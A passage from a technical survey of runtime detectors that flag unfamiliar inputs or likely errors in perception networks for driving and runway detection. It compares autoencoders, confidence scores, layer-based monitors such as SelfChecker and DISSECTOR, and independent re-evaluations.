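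Testing several properties increases false alarms. If each of the four tests rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they can reject up to 4%. The false alarm rate can also rise in places absent from the training set. In the runway experiment, the check rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, all of which showed new runways.

Separate cutoffs also miss unusual combinations of normal values. Torens and colleagues therefore describe a second option, the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the properties vary together:

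d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

Here v is the list of an image's four values, μ is the list of their averages over the training images, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. Suppose the detector uses only entropy and edges, which have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6, while an image 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 4.7. Separate cutoffs at two standard deviations would accept both images, but a distance cutoff of 3 would reject the second.

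These statistics can reveal darkness, haze or a dirty lens, but they contain almost no information about what is in the picture. Turning a photograph upside down changes none of the four numbers, and shuffling its pixels into a meaningless pattern changes only the one that measures edges. A runway and a motorway photographed in the same light could easily have similar values.

### Distance from the training images

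A detector can get a richer description of an image from a second network. To check for rain and snow, DeepRoad passed each road image through VGG, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and extracted two sets of internal values. One describes the shapes in the image, and the other describes its texture by recording which visual features tend to occur together. DeepRoad then compressed these thousands of values to three using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It measured the distance from the new image to each stored training image and averaged the 100 smallest distances, so that one stray training image could not make an odd input look normal.

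VGG had no part in steering the car, so this check still examines only the input. It responds to more of an image's content than brightness or entropy can, but the comparison slows as the training set grows. DeepRoad used only 600 training images, shrunk to 120 by 90 pixels. When Stocco and colleagues rebuilt the check with 3,000 images, they found that it required too much computation to use while driving.

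*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) updates the idea with vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied images. The detector learns how its training images are distributed in the foundation model's internal values, then scores each new image by how densely the training images fill the region around it. A separate driving network was more likely to make errors on the images the detector flagged, even though the detector had no access to that network.

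### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Engineers train it on normal images only. Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in those images, and it usually does badly on images that lack them. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

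d(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j (x_j − x′_j)²

where n is the number of pixel values.

In a simple example, normal images have two pixels that always match. An autoencoder can store their average as a single number and use it for both pixels. It rebuilds (0.6, 0.6) perfectly, but it rebuilds (0.2, 0.8) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.09. However, it could also perfectly rebuild an unfamiliar image, such as (0.9, 0.9) if all the training images had values between 0.4 and 0.6. Similarly, the validators that accepted every generated ImageNet picture did so because they had learned to rebuild almost anything.

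SelfOracle, the driving detector by Stocco and colleagues, uses this method. A person first drove ten laps of each of three simulated tracks in normal conditions, which produced 124,638 training images. After training the autoencoder, the researchers measured its error on these images and fitted a gamma distribution to the results:

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

In this formula, e is the reconstruction error, α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A gamma distribution is a reasonable choice because the sum of the squared errors approximately follows one if the error at each pixel follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that varies between pixels. The fitted α and β are the values that make the observed errors most probable. The fitted curve and the target false alarm rate then determine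 the threshold for the averaged error.

Stocco and colleagues tried five ways of rebuilding the image on the 72 test drives, most of which had added darkness, rain, snow or fog. They also tried their own version of DeepRoad's check, since the original code was not available. The table shows the results across all three steering networks at a target false alarm rate of 5%. False alarm rates are calculated only over stretches of driving that did not lead to a failure.

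| Method | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Alarms that were correct, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (codes each image as a probability distribution) | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder (one hidden layer) | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Deep autoencoder (five layers) | 56% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 30% |
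| Sequence network (predicts each frame from earlier ones) | 10% | 0% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Convolutional autoencoder (works on small patches) | 4% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 19% |
| DeepRoad's distance check | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results do not. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, the variational autoencoder caught 56% of failures and the simple autoencoder caught 60%. The simple autoencoder also needs little computation.

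The two weakest reconstruction methods performed poorly partly because their thresholds were too high. The sequence network's AUROC nearly matched the variational autoencoder's, so a lower threshold would have caught more failures, but finding it would have required a better-fitting curve or examples of failures.

Engineers can also set the threshold using examples of invalid input. Dola and colleagues, who used a variational autoencoder to filter test images before deployment, chose a second dataset to represent invalid input, with images of the same size but none of the same categories. They then picked the threshold that best separated the two datasets, as measured by the F1 score. This avoids relying on the shape of a curve, but unlike SelfOracle's threshold, which needs only normal driving data, the result depends on which invalid dataset the engineers choose. Real invalid inputs may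 resemble valid ones much more closely than that dataset does.

Averaging over the whole image can hide a small but important object. In the earlier example of SelfOracle's fitted curve, the average error was about 0.038 and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate was about 0.056. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a pedestrian fills 1% of an otherwise average image. Even if the autoencoder reconstructed every pixel of the pedestrian with the maximum possible error, the average error would rise only to about 0.048, too low to trigger an alarm. Reconstruction is therefore better suited to detecting changes that affect most of the image, such as heavy rain, than to detecting small objects, such as a pedestrian.

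### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check camera images for conditions that no other sensor measures. The system sends the model an image and a written list of conditions, and the model returns the ones it detects. Engineers can add a condition by editing the list. The model can also check whether an image belongs to the task, as GPT-5.1 did in the DeepNaqqal study.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four such models as sensors for a driving system's ODD. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including types of road marking, kinds of weather and hard-to-read signs. GPT-4o named the right condition for 40% of the images when it received the whole list at once. Splitting the list between five prompts, each written for an expert in one area such as weather or signs, raised this to 59%. Adding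 detailed instructions to reason step by step raised it to 73%. With a prompt that asked it to reassess its first answers, the model scored only 36%.

With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%. Ünal and colleagues judged this too low for a car to rely on the models alone, because a missed condition could let the driving system switch on where it is unsafe. They recommend the models for tasks such as checking a route in advance, when a person can catch the mistakes. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. However, the test was fairly easy, with mostly daytime images that showed each condition clearly.

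The test could not measure false alarms because each image had only one condition on record. A second test measured them on street scenes with more common features, such as roads and standard signs. In that test, 18% of GPT-4o's detections and 29% of Gemini's were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false detection can make a car stop or hand over control for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

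The best prompt uses about 24,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per image and requires sending the image to the model five times. Checking every frame from a camera that delivers ten frames a second would take about 245,000 tokens a second. Checking once every ten seconds would reduce this to about 2,450 tokens a second. That interval is reasonable for checking the weather or road type but far too long for detecting a pedestrian.

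Ünal and colleagues do not report the delay in seconds, but even a short delay matters in a car, which travels about 27 metres in two seconds at 30 mph. The five prompts in the best method do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Another version fed each answer into the next prompt, so its five prompts had to run one after another, and it scored lower, at 68%.

A detector that uses a vision-language model to apply a written list of conditions may give different answers for the same input. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports that models used to identify objects in traffic could produce different outputs from the same input, and that all the models it tested hallucinated quite often. A rule about an aircraft's bank angle, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same reading. An inspector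 can read the list of conditions as easily as the aircraft's landing limits, but cannot read the model that applies the list, so certifying the list would not certify the detector.

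## Detectors that examine the network's layers and answers

A detector that examines only the image is unlikely to detect that a network is about to misread a clear, ordinary sign. But the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the answer may contain evidence of the mistake. A detector can use the final scores, the values in earlier layers, or both. Such a detector is specific to one network, so engineers have to refit it, or at least recheck its threshold, each time they retrain that network.

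### Scores from the final answer

The score that takes the least computation is the confidence that a classifier already produces, called the maximum softmax probability, or p_max. The detector raises an alarm when p_max is low. It needs no extra training, but it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Among its wrong answers, 75% had a confidence above 70%, and 63% had a confidence above 80%. Rejecting every answer at or below 80% would therefore have caught only 37% of the errors. That threshold could still be useful if it rejected almost no correct answers.

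Softmax also discards information. As the traffic-sign example showed, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the same 99% confidence as −4, −9 and −10. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, log is the natural logarithm and T is a constant, usually 1. The first set of scores has an energy of −6.0 and the second an energy of 4.0, so a detector with a threshold of 0 accepts the first input and rejects the second. With T = 1, the two measures are related by log p_max = z_max + E(x), where z_max is the largest raw score. Energy helps only if unfamiliar images produce low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure. It also can't reveal the error when a familiar-looking sign gets a high raw score for the wrong class.

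Engineers can instead train a second network to predict the first one's errors. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published in 2019, estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign a 70% probability of being a yield sign and a 30% probability of being a stop sign. Its confidence is 70%, but ConfidNet learns to predict 30% for this image. ConfidNet has few such examples to learn from, because a well-trained classifier makes few errors on its own training images. Xiao and colleagues blame this shortage for ConfidNet's limited performance in their tests.

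### Several answers to the same image

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. If M networks give the probabilities p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, the ensemble's answer comes from their average, p̄. The entropy of a set of probabilities measures how uncertain it is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

A detector can use H(p̄), the total uncertainty, or isolate the part that comes from disagreement between the networks:

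D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

For example, two networks that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign might both give each sign a 50% probability for one image. For another image, the first network might be 99% sure of a 30 and the second 99% sure of an 80. The average probability of each sign is 50% for both images, so H(p̄) is 1 bit for both, but D is 0 for the first image and 0.92 bits for the second. A smudged sign is likely to resemble the first case, while an unfamiliar object is more likely to resemble the second, because nothing in training led the networks to agree on it.

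H(p̄) is better for catching errors, because the system has an even chance of being wrong about either image. D is better for finding unfamiliar images without rejecting ambiguous ones. Neither score detects an error that all the networks make confidently, which can happen if they were trained on the same mislabelled images.

An ensemble of five networks also needs roughly five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout, a 2016 method by Gal and Ghahramani, avoids training and storing several networks. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. If engineers leave it on after training, the network gives slightly different answers each time it processes the same image, and the formulas above apply to those answers. The network still has to process each image several times.

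Another approach changes the image instead of the network. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) compares a classifier's answers for an image and for altered copies of it. One test used a classifier with 70% accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Comparing its answers for the original and a single altered copy detected its errors about as well as maximum softmax probability did. The full method feeds the classifier's outputs for all the copies into a small second network trained to recognise errors. It beat the softmax score on all three classifiers tested, except on one measure in one experiment. Engineers must choose alterations that preserve the right answer, which mirroring does for a photograph of a cat but not for a "turn left" sign.

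A more recent method, *COOkeD* (2025), combines three kinds of classifier. The first is an ordinary network trained only on the task. The second uses a large model trained on images and text to compare the image with the class names. The third is a simple classifier that uses the large model's internal features. Classifiers trained on different data should be less likely to make the same mistakes than five copies of one design.

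### What the earlier layers can reveal

Confidence describes only the last step of the network's calculation. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Kaya and colleagues that a network can reach the correct answer in an earlier layer and then replace it with a wrong one, which Kaya's team calls "overthinking".

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a small network for reading handwritten digits that misread a 6 as a 1. The values in its first layer resembled those for a 1, but the values in its second and third layers resembled those for a 6. A detector with access to these layers could detect that two of the three did not support the final answer, even if the network's confidence was high.

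However, one inconsistent layer is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. When the same network correctly classified a 3, its third layer resembled a 2. Xiao and colleagues checked the general pattern on four image collections and three networks. In every combination they tested, they found a statistically significant relationship between an answer's correctness and its consistency with the layers. With thousands of test images, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, so this result justifies building a detector but does not show how well it will work.

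Detectors can use a layer's values in two ways. They can check whether the values are normal for the class the network chose, or they can find the class the values most resemble and compare that class with the network's answer.

### Recording the normal range

The simplest check of the first kind stores the smallest and largest value that each neuron, or unit of the network, took on training images of a class. Together, these limits form a box. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, and six correctly classified stop signs produced these pairs of values:

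(1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8), (9, 8), (9, 9)

The box runs from 1 to 9 for both neurons. If the network labels a new image "stop" and the neurons' values are (5, 12), the detector raises an alarm because 12 is above 9. It accepts (5, 5), although no training image produced similar values.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) reduce this problem in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* by sorting the training values into clusters and drawing a box around each. In the example, one box runs from 1 to 2 for both neurons and the other from 8 to 9, so the detector now rejects (5, 5). Together, the two boxes cover only 3% of the original box's area. But smaller boxes raise the risk of false alarms. For example, an ordinary stop sign that produces (3, 2) falls outside both. The paper therefore introduces a measure of how well a set of boxes fits the data,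 which helps engineers choose the clustering settings.

A single misclassified training image can make a box too large. If the network labelled a yield sign "stop" during training and its values were (14, 3), including it would stretch the box to 14, and the detector would then accept similar errors. Guérin and colleagues credit two earlier papers with the idea of leaving such images out, and doing so slightly improved a detector in their own test.

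Real layers have many more neurons, so some ordinary images will fall outside a box by chance. If each of 200 neurons is outside its limits on 0.1% of ordinary images, independently of the others, then 18% of ordinary images will have at least one neuron outside. If the detector raises an alarm only when at least three neurons are outside, about 0.1% of ordinary images will trigger it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a detector that counts neurons in this way. For each class, it uses only neurons whose values stay on one side of zero, and it sets their limits to exclude the values seen when the network answered wrongly.

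*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier detector that records only whether each neuron is on or off. For each class, it stores the patterns produced by correctly classified training images. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons. On a German traffic sign dataset, with γ = 3, it raised an alarm for 4.58% of the images, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. That proportion is high for a detector that learned only from correct answers, but it does not measure how many errors the detector missed.

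A slight change to an image can change its on/off pattern. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) therefore calculates which patterns could result from small variations of each training image, and stores them all. The detector then provably never raises an alarm for an input within the chosen distance of a training image. The researchers tested it in a laboratory on a network that used camera images to choose points for a vehicle to steer towards. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detector caught roughly the same share of unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness, construction work and ice on the track. At ten images a second, with every image counted separately, false alarms would fall from about 223 an hour to 45.

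### Combining evidence from several layers

A box treats each neuron separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of normal values. Deep Validation, the 2019 detector by Wu and colleagues, uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead. This method learns a curved boundary around examples of a single group. For a list of layer values v, it computes

g(v) = Σ_i α_i K(v_i, v) − ρ

where the v_i are values from training images, K measures how similar two lists are, and training sets the weights α_i and the offset ρ. The result is positive inside the boundary and negative outside.

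As AISecPaperShare, in a summary of *Deep Validation*, describes it, the method relies on the observation that images of different classes activate different patterns as they pass through the layers. It works as follows:

1. For every class and every layer, train a one-class SVM on the values that training images of that class produce.
2. When a new image arrives, note the class c that the network chooses.
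3. At each layer, measure the signed distance of the image's values from the boundary for class c.
4. Add up the distances, and raise an alarm if the total deviation exceeds a threshold.

With g_l,c for the boundary function of class c at layer l, the score is

s(x) = −Σ_l g_l,c(v_l)

In an invented example, four layers give g values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 and −0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The score is 0.8, so the detector raises an alarm. Adding the distances lets small deviations in many layers count as much as a large one in a single layer. But a very normal layer can offset abnormal ones. If the first value were 1.1 instead of 0.3, the score would be zero.

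SaneDL, another layer-based detector from 2019, raises an alarm if any one of its checks fails. Lu and colleagues insert autoencoders between a network's layers. Each one learns to compress and rebuild the values that its layer produces for training images, much as SelfOracle rebuilds whole camera images. The autoencoders only read these values, so they do not change the network's answers. The threshold for each check is

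Thres = δ × (1/m) Σ_j Loss(IR_j)

where IR_j is the list of values that training image j produces at that layer, m is the number of training images, and Loss is the reconstruction error. Lu and colleagues found that values of δ from 2 to 4 worked well. If the average error is 0.02 and δ is 3, the check fails when the error exceeds 0.06.

The researchers tested SaneDL by replacing some images in a test set with images from another collection. The networks in the table are standard image classifiers of different sizes.

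| Task | Invalid images | Network | Invalid images caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.2% | 1.6% | 0.998 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | AlexNet | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.999 |
| Traffic signs | Commercial logos | AlexNet | 94.5% | 10.0% | 0.981 |
| Traffic signs | Commercial logos | VGG-16 | 92.7% | 8.0% | 0.972 |

The digits are easy to detect because they look so unlike clothing. Logos are a more realistic test, since a car's camera could well mistake one for a sign, and SaneDL raised four to six times as many false alarms with them as with the digits. If one sign-like object in 1,000 were a logo, fewer than 1% of the alarms for the AlexNet sign reader would be correct. The experiment also scored each alarm by which collection the image came from, so rejecting a traffic sign that the network misread did not count as correct.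 SaneDL's rates therefore cannot be compared with those of detectors scored on the network's errors.

Researchers have not agreed on which layers a detector should examine. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trains a one-class detector on an early layer and reports substantially better results than earlier methods on several datasets. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* notes that many methods are generic and leave the choice of layer open.

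Access to a layer does not ensure good results either. Guerin and colleagues applied an isolation forest for each class to the third layer of a small CIFAR-10 network and compared this detector with an autoencoder that examined the image. An isolation forest flags values that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The autoencoder was much better at finding photographs with altered brightness. When the goal was to catch the network's errors, the autoencoder discarded more correct answers, but the isolation forest, by their figures, caught errors no better than random alarms would have.

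### Checking whether the layers support the answer

DISSECTOR follows the network's calculation from layer to layer. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), confidence in the prediction should increase through the layers when the network can handle the input, whereas an input beyond its abilities tends to produce confused predictions along the way.

The detector needs a guess from each layer, so engineers attach a small classifier, called a sub-model, to several of them and train it on the layer's values. Let c be the network's final answer. If a sub-model gives c the probability p_c, and gives its most likely other class the probability p_r, its support for the final answer is

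p_c / (p_c + p_r)

DISSECTOR takes a weighted average of these values, usually with more weight on later layers. The next table uses invented numbers. The weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the network labels both images "stop".

| | First sub-model: stop, best rival | Second | Third | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Image B | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.52 |

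The third sub-model classifies both images as "stop", but the first two predict a different sign for image B. A threshold of 0.7 would reject image B.

Wang and colleagues report that DISSECTOR achieves an average AUROC of 0.89 and adds a delay of only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. Xiao and colleagues measured an average of about 50 milliseconds because they included the time the sub-models take to produce their probabilities. A deployed system needs those probabilities for every new input, so the longer time is a better estimate of the delay in practice. Xiao and colleagues also point out that building the sub-models takes a lot of manual work and that DISSECTOR has no rule for setting its threshold.

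SelfChecker, the detector by Xiao and colleagues, needs no sub-models. It uses kernel density estimation, which turns a set of examples into a smooth curve showing where they are concentrated. For m training values x_1 to x_m, the density at x is

f(x) = (1/(mh)) Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h)

where K is a bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a layer has one neuron. Three training images of a 3 gave the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three images of an 8 gave 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With h = 0.1, a new image with the value 0.5 has a density of 1.00 for the 3s and 0.20 for the 8s, so this layer points to a 3.

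The complete method has two stages. Before the network goes into use:

1. SelfChecker fits a density curve for every combination of class and layer, using the training images. It ignores neurons whose values hardly vary.
2. On a separate set of labelled images, it finds the class that each layer points to.
3. For each answer the network can give, it tries every combination of layers and keeps the one that detects errors with the highest F1 score.

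For each new input:

1. SelfChecker takes the layers it selected for the network's answer. It proposes an alarm if at least half of them point to other classes.
2. A second group of layers then takes a weighted vote on which class the image shows. If the winner matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the winner differs, SelfChecker raises an alarm, even if the first group did not propose one, and offers the winner as an alternative answer.

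On VGG-16, with pictures of clothing, using only the selected layers instead of all of them raised the number of errors caught from 209 to 317 of 625, but also raised false alarms from 230 to 329. On the same pictures, the second vote reduced false alarms for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, from 323 to 91, while correct alarms fell only from 402 to 376.

Trying every combination of layers works only for small networks. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 50 would have about 10¹⁵. Engineers would need a faster search for the much deeper networks in common use today.

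A third detector, *NIC* (2019), targets adversarial attacks. It learns models of which active neurons in one layer normally lead to which active neurons in the next. These models can reveal an input whose values look normal in both layers but do not normally occur together. NIC combines the outputs of many such models into one decision.

### How many errors they caught

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other detectors on ordinary test images, using ten combinations of network and image dataset. They counted an alarm as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. The table gives the averages.

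| Detector | What it examines | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | The image | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| ConfidNet | The network's late features | 54.3% | 4.0% |
| DISSECTOR | Several layers, through sub-models | 60.1% | 7.7% |
| SelfChecker | Several layers | 60.6% | 2.0% |

SelfOracle caught only about twice as many errors as random alarms at the same rate would have. Xiao and colleagues explain that its design suits video, in which each frame resembles the last. Another likely reason is that the test images came from the same source as the training images, so little in the images themselves distinguished the ones the network would get wrong. The other three detectors used the network's internal values and caught more than half of the errors.

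SelfChecker greatly reduced the error rates of some of these networks. ResNet-20 mislabelled 30.5% of the photographs in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. SelfChecker rejected 2,961 of the 10,000 test photographs, and the network mislabelled only 8.2% of the rest. On clothing, rejecting 467 images reduced the network's error rate from 7.3% to 3.7% on the remaining images.

The comparison did not include a plain threshold on softmax confidence. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, SelfChecker caught 49% of errors with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. In Xiao and colleagues' earlier example with the same network and dataset, rejecting answers with a confidence of 80% or less would have caught 37% of errors with almost no extra computation. The false alarm rate for that threshold is missing, so it is unclear how much of SelfChecker's benefit comes from examining the layers. The results also come from SelfChecker's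 own developers, and other researchers have since re-examined detectors of this kind, for example in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024).

Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on recordings of the steering networks DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, which Stocco and colleagues had released. A steering network has no classes, so they labelled its outputs as normal or anomalous and treated an unusually low density as a sign of an anomaly. On DAVE-2, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 failures and SelfOracle caught 156, but SelfChecker's false alarm rate was higher, at 9.4% compared with 7.3%. On Chauffeur, SelfChecker caught 93% of failures and SelfOracle caught 81%, with similar false alarm rates. Only about a third of SelfChecker's alarms on DAVE-2 and a quarter on Chauffeur were correct.

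The successor, SelfChecker++, uses the same method as SelfChecker to decide when to raise an alarm, and their results on the ten original combinations are identical. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, reports that SelfChecker++ caught an average of 63.1% of wrong answers, with false alarms on 5.8% of correct ones. Its average detection rate is higher than SelfChecker's because the later paper added two combinations. In one of them, a small network labelled only 44% of the CIFAR-100 photographs correctly. The detector caught 92% of the network's errors by raising an alarm on about 73% of all the photographs, including nearly half of those labelled correctly.

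### Offering another answer

SelfChecker's alternative answers are much less useful than its alarms. Replacing the network's answer with the alternative after each alarm raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points on average on ten-class datasets, but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues found that the alternatives helped when the separate set of labelled images had more than 200 images per class, whereas the set for CIFAR-100 had only 100. Finding the right class among a hundred is also harder than recognising that the network's choice is wrong.

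SelfChecker++ gets its alternative by cleaning up the image. It uses a generator G, a network that has learned to turn a list of random numbers z into pictures resembling the training images. After an alarm, it searches for the generated picture closest to the input x:

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

The original network then labels G(z*) instead of x. The idea is that the generator can reproduce the general shape of the object but not the small changes an attacker made.

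In tests that included adversarial attacks, the original networks classified an average of 48.7% of images correctly. SelfChecker's alternative answers raised this to 51.2%, and those of SelfChecker++ raised it to 69.6%. Cleaning up every image gave only 55.3%, because the generator also removes details that the network needs, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy. Using the alarm to choose which images to repair therefore limits the damage to those that need no repair. But SelfChecker++ still got about 30% of answers wrong, which is too many for a system that acts on them without further checks.

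SelfChecker++ caught an average of 70% of the errors caused by attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. DISSECTOR caught between 1% and 77%, depending on the attack and the image collection, although Wang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 0.998 for it on adversarial inputs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the detection threshold, which does not affect AUROC. They set the threshold using ordinary images, as an engineer without examples of the attack would have to. The attacks in these tests aimed to fool the network, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

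### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Data for building it | Extra work for each input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | Final scores | Ordinary images, to set the threshold | Almost none | Errors have weaker scores |
| Ensemble or dropout | Final probabilities and control of training | The usual training data | Several runs of a network | Answers vary when they are wrong |
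| Altered copies | Final probabilities | Labelled images, including errors | Several runs of the network | Correct answers survive the alterations |
| Boxes and on/off patterns | One or more layers | Labelled training images | A quick comparison | Errors give values outside the recorded ones |
| Deep Validation | Many layers | Labelled training images | One SVM calculation per layer | Errors lie far from the chosen class in total |
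| SaneDL | Several layers | Training images without labels | One small autoencoder per check | Invalid inputs are hard to rebuild in some layer |
| DISSECTOR | Several layers | Labelled images to train sub-models | About 50 ms | Support for a right answer grows from layer to layer |
| SelfChecker | Most or all layers | Labelled training images and a separate labelled set | About 35 ms | Future inputs resemble both sets |

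The two times come from the same desktop computer with a graphics card, so they are useful mainly for comparison. SelfChecker took 63 to 68 milliseconds on the steering networks because it analysed 32 frames before each decision. Xiao and colleagues consider this too slow for real-time driving. When SelfChecker++ raises an alarm, the search for a cleaner image brings the total to between 68 and 259 milliseconds, depending on the network.

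A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually receives only the model's answers, perhaps with some probabilities. It can still ask the same question several times or alter the input, but only the model's owner can build a detector that uses the layers.

SelfChecker is not a complete safeguard on its own because of its assumption about future inputs. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a detector of unfamiliar inputs first and using SelfChecker on whatever passes. This addresses both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers on familiar ones, but either detector can raise a false alarm. If each rejects 2% of correct answers and they rarely reject the same ones, the combined system rejects almost 4%.

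Recent work suggests that better scores alone will not solve the problem. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar objects could not fully separate the two using a large network's internal features. If two images produce nearly the same values in a layer, no score that uses only that layer can separate them. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues instead checked whether the network had detected specific features, such as the runway's edges. Engineers can compare a list of such features with the task's requirements, which they cannot do with a density curve over hundreds of unnamed neurons. But the approach depends on identifying the right features inside the network, and a network can detect the runway's edges and still miscalculate its position.

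## How well detectors hold up under independent tests

Most of the published detection rates for SelfOracle, SaneDL and SelfChecker come from their own developers. A few other researchers have rebuilt such detectors or rerun the original code, with mixed results. Theorists have also shown that better engineering could not eliminate all of the failures.

### Three detectors on one runway network

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is informative because it tested three kinds of detector on the same network and images. The network was YOLOv5-n, a small model that draws boxes around objects. The researchers trained it on 6,410 computer-generated pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, instead of the usual 50%. By this standard, the network was wrong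 on 20.2% of the test images.

The detectors ran in series. Position rules and image statistics screened each image first. After the network ran, activation boxes checked whether the values in its last layer before the output fell within ranges recorded from correct detections. The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all images.

| Detectors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct answers discarded (availability cost) | Share of errors caught | Share of correct answers discarded |
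|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Position rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the detectors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of the images. Random alarms on the same number of images would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the activation boxes flagged errors much more often than correct answers. The position rules and image statistics did little better than chance, although neither was designed to find errors on ordinary images.

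The combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which shows that the detectors overlap little. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors complement each other, but it doesn't show that each specialises in a different kind of error. Three detectors with independent alarms would together have caught 51% of the errors at these individual rates.

In a second test, the researchers altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths, and ran the image statistics and activation boxes on them. The image statistics had a residual hazard of zero in several conditions, but in five of the fifteen they rejected every image, which gives the same score as switching the network off. For strongly brightened images, for example, the safety gain was 0.605 and the availability cost 0.395. These add up to 1, so the detector had rejected every image.

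In six of the other ten conditions, the image statistics rejected a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. The next table shows four of the fifteen conditions. Each pair of figures gives the share of errors rejected, then the share of correct answers rejected.

| Alteration | Network wrong | Image statistics | Activation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76%, 79% | 22%, 12% |
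| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16%, 22% | 16%, 18% |
| Brightness, strong | 61% | 100%, 100% | 34%, 25% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 46% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the activation boxes are less effective on altered images, where they caught far fewer errors. In fog, however, the activation boxes were the only detector that could tell errors from correct answers. In heavy noise they did much worse than chance. This may be because the detector examines the values behind each bounding box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for networks that locate objects in laser scans, makes the same point about detectors that rely on confidence, noting that a missed object may leave no candidate detection.

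The researchers conclude that current levels of availability "remain insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". They chose simple detectors to illustrate a framework, so their results do not show the best achievable performance.

### Rerunning other people's tools

More elaborate tools may do better, provided that other people can get them to work. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried this with three of them:

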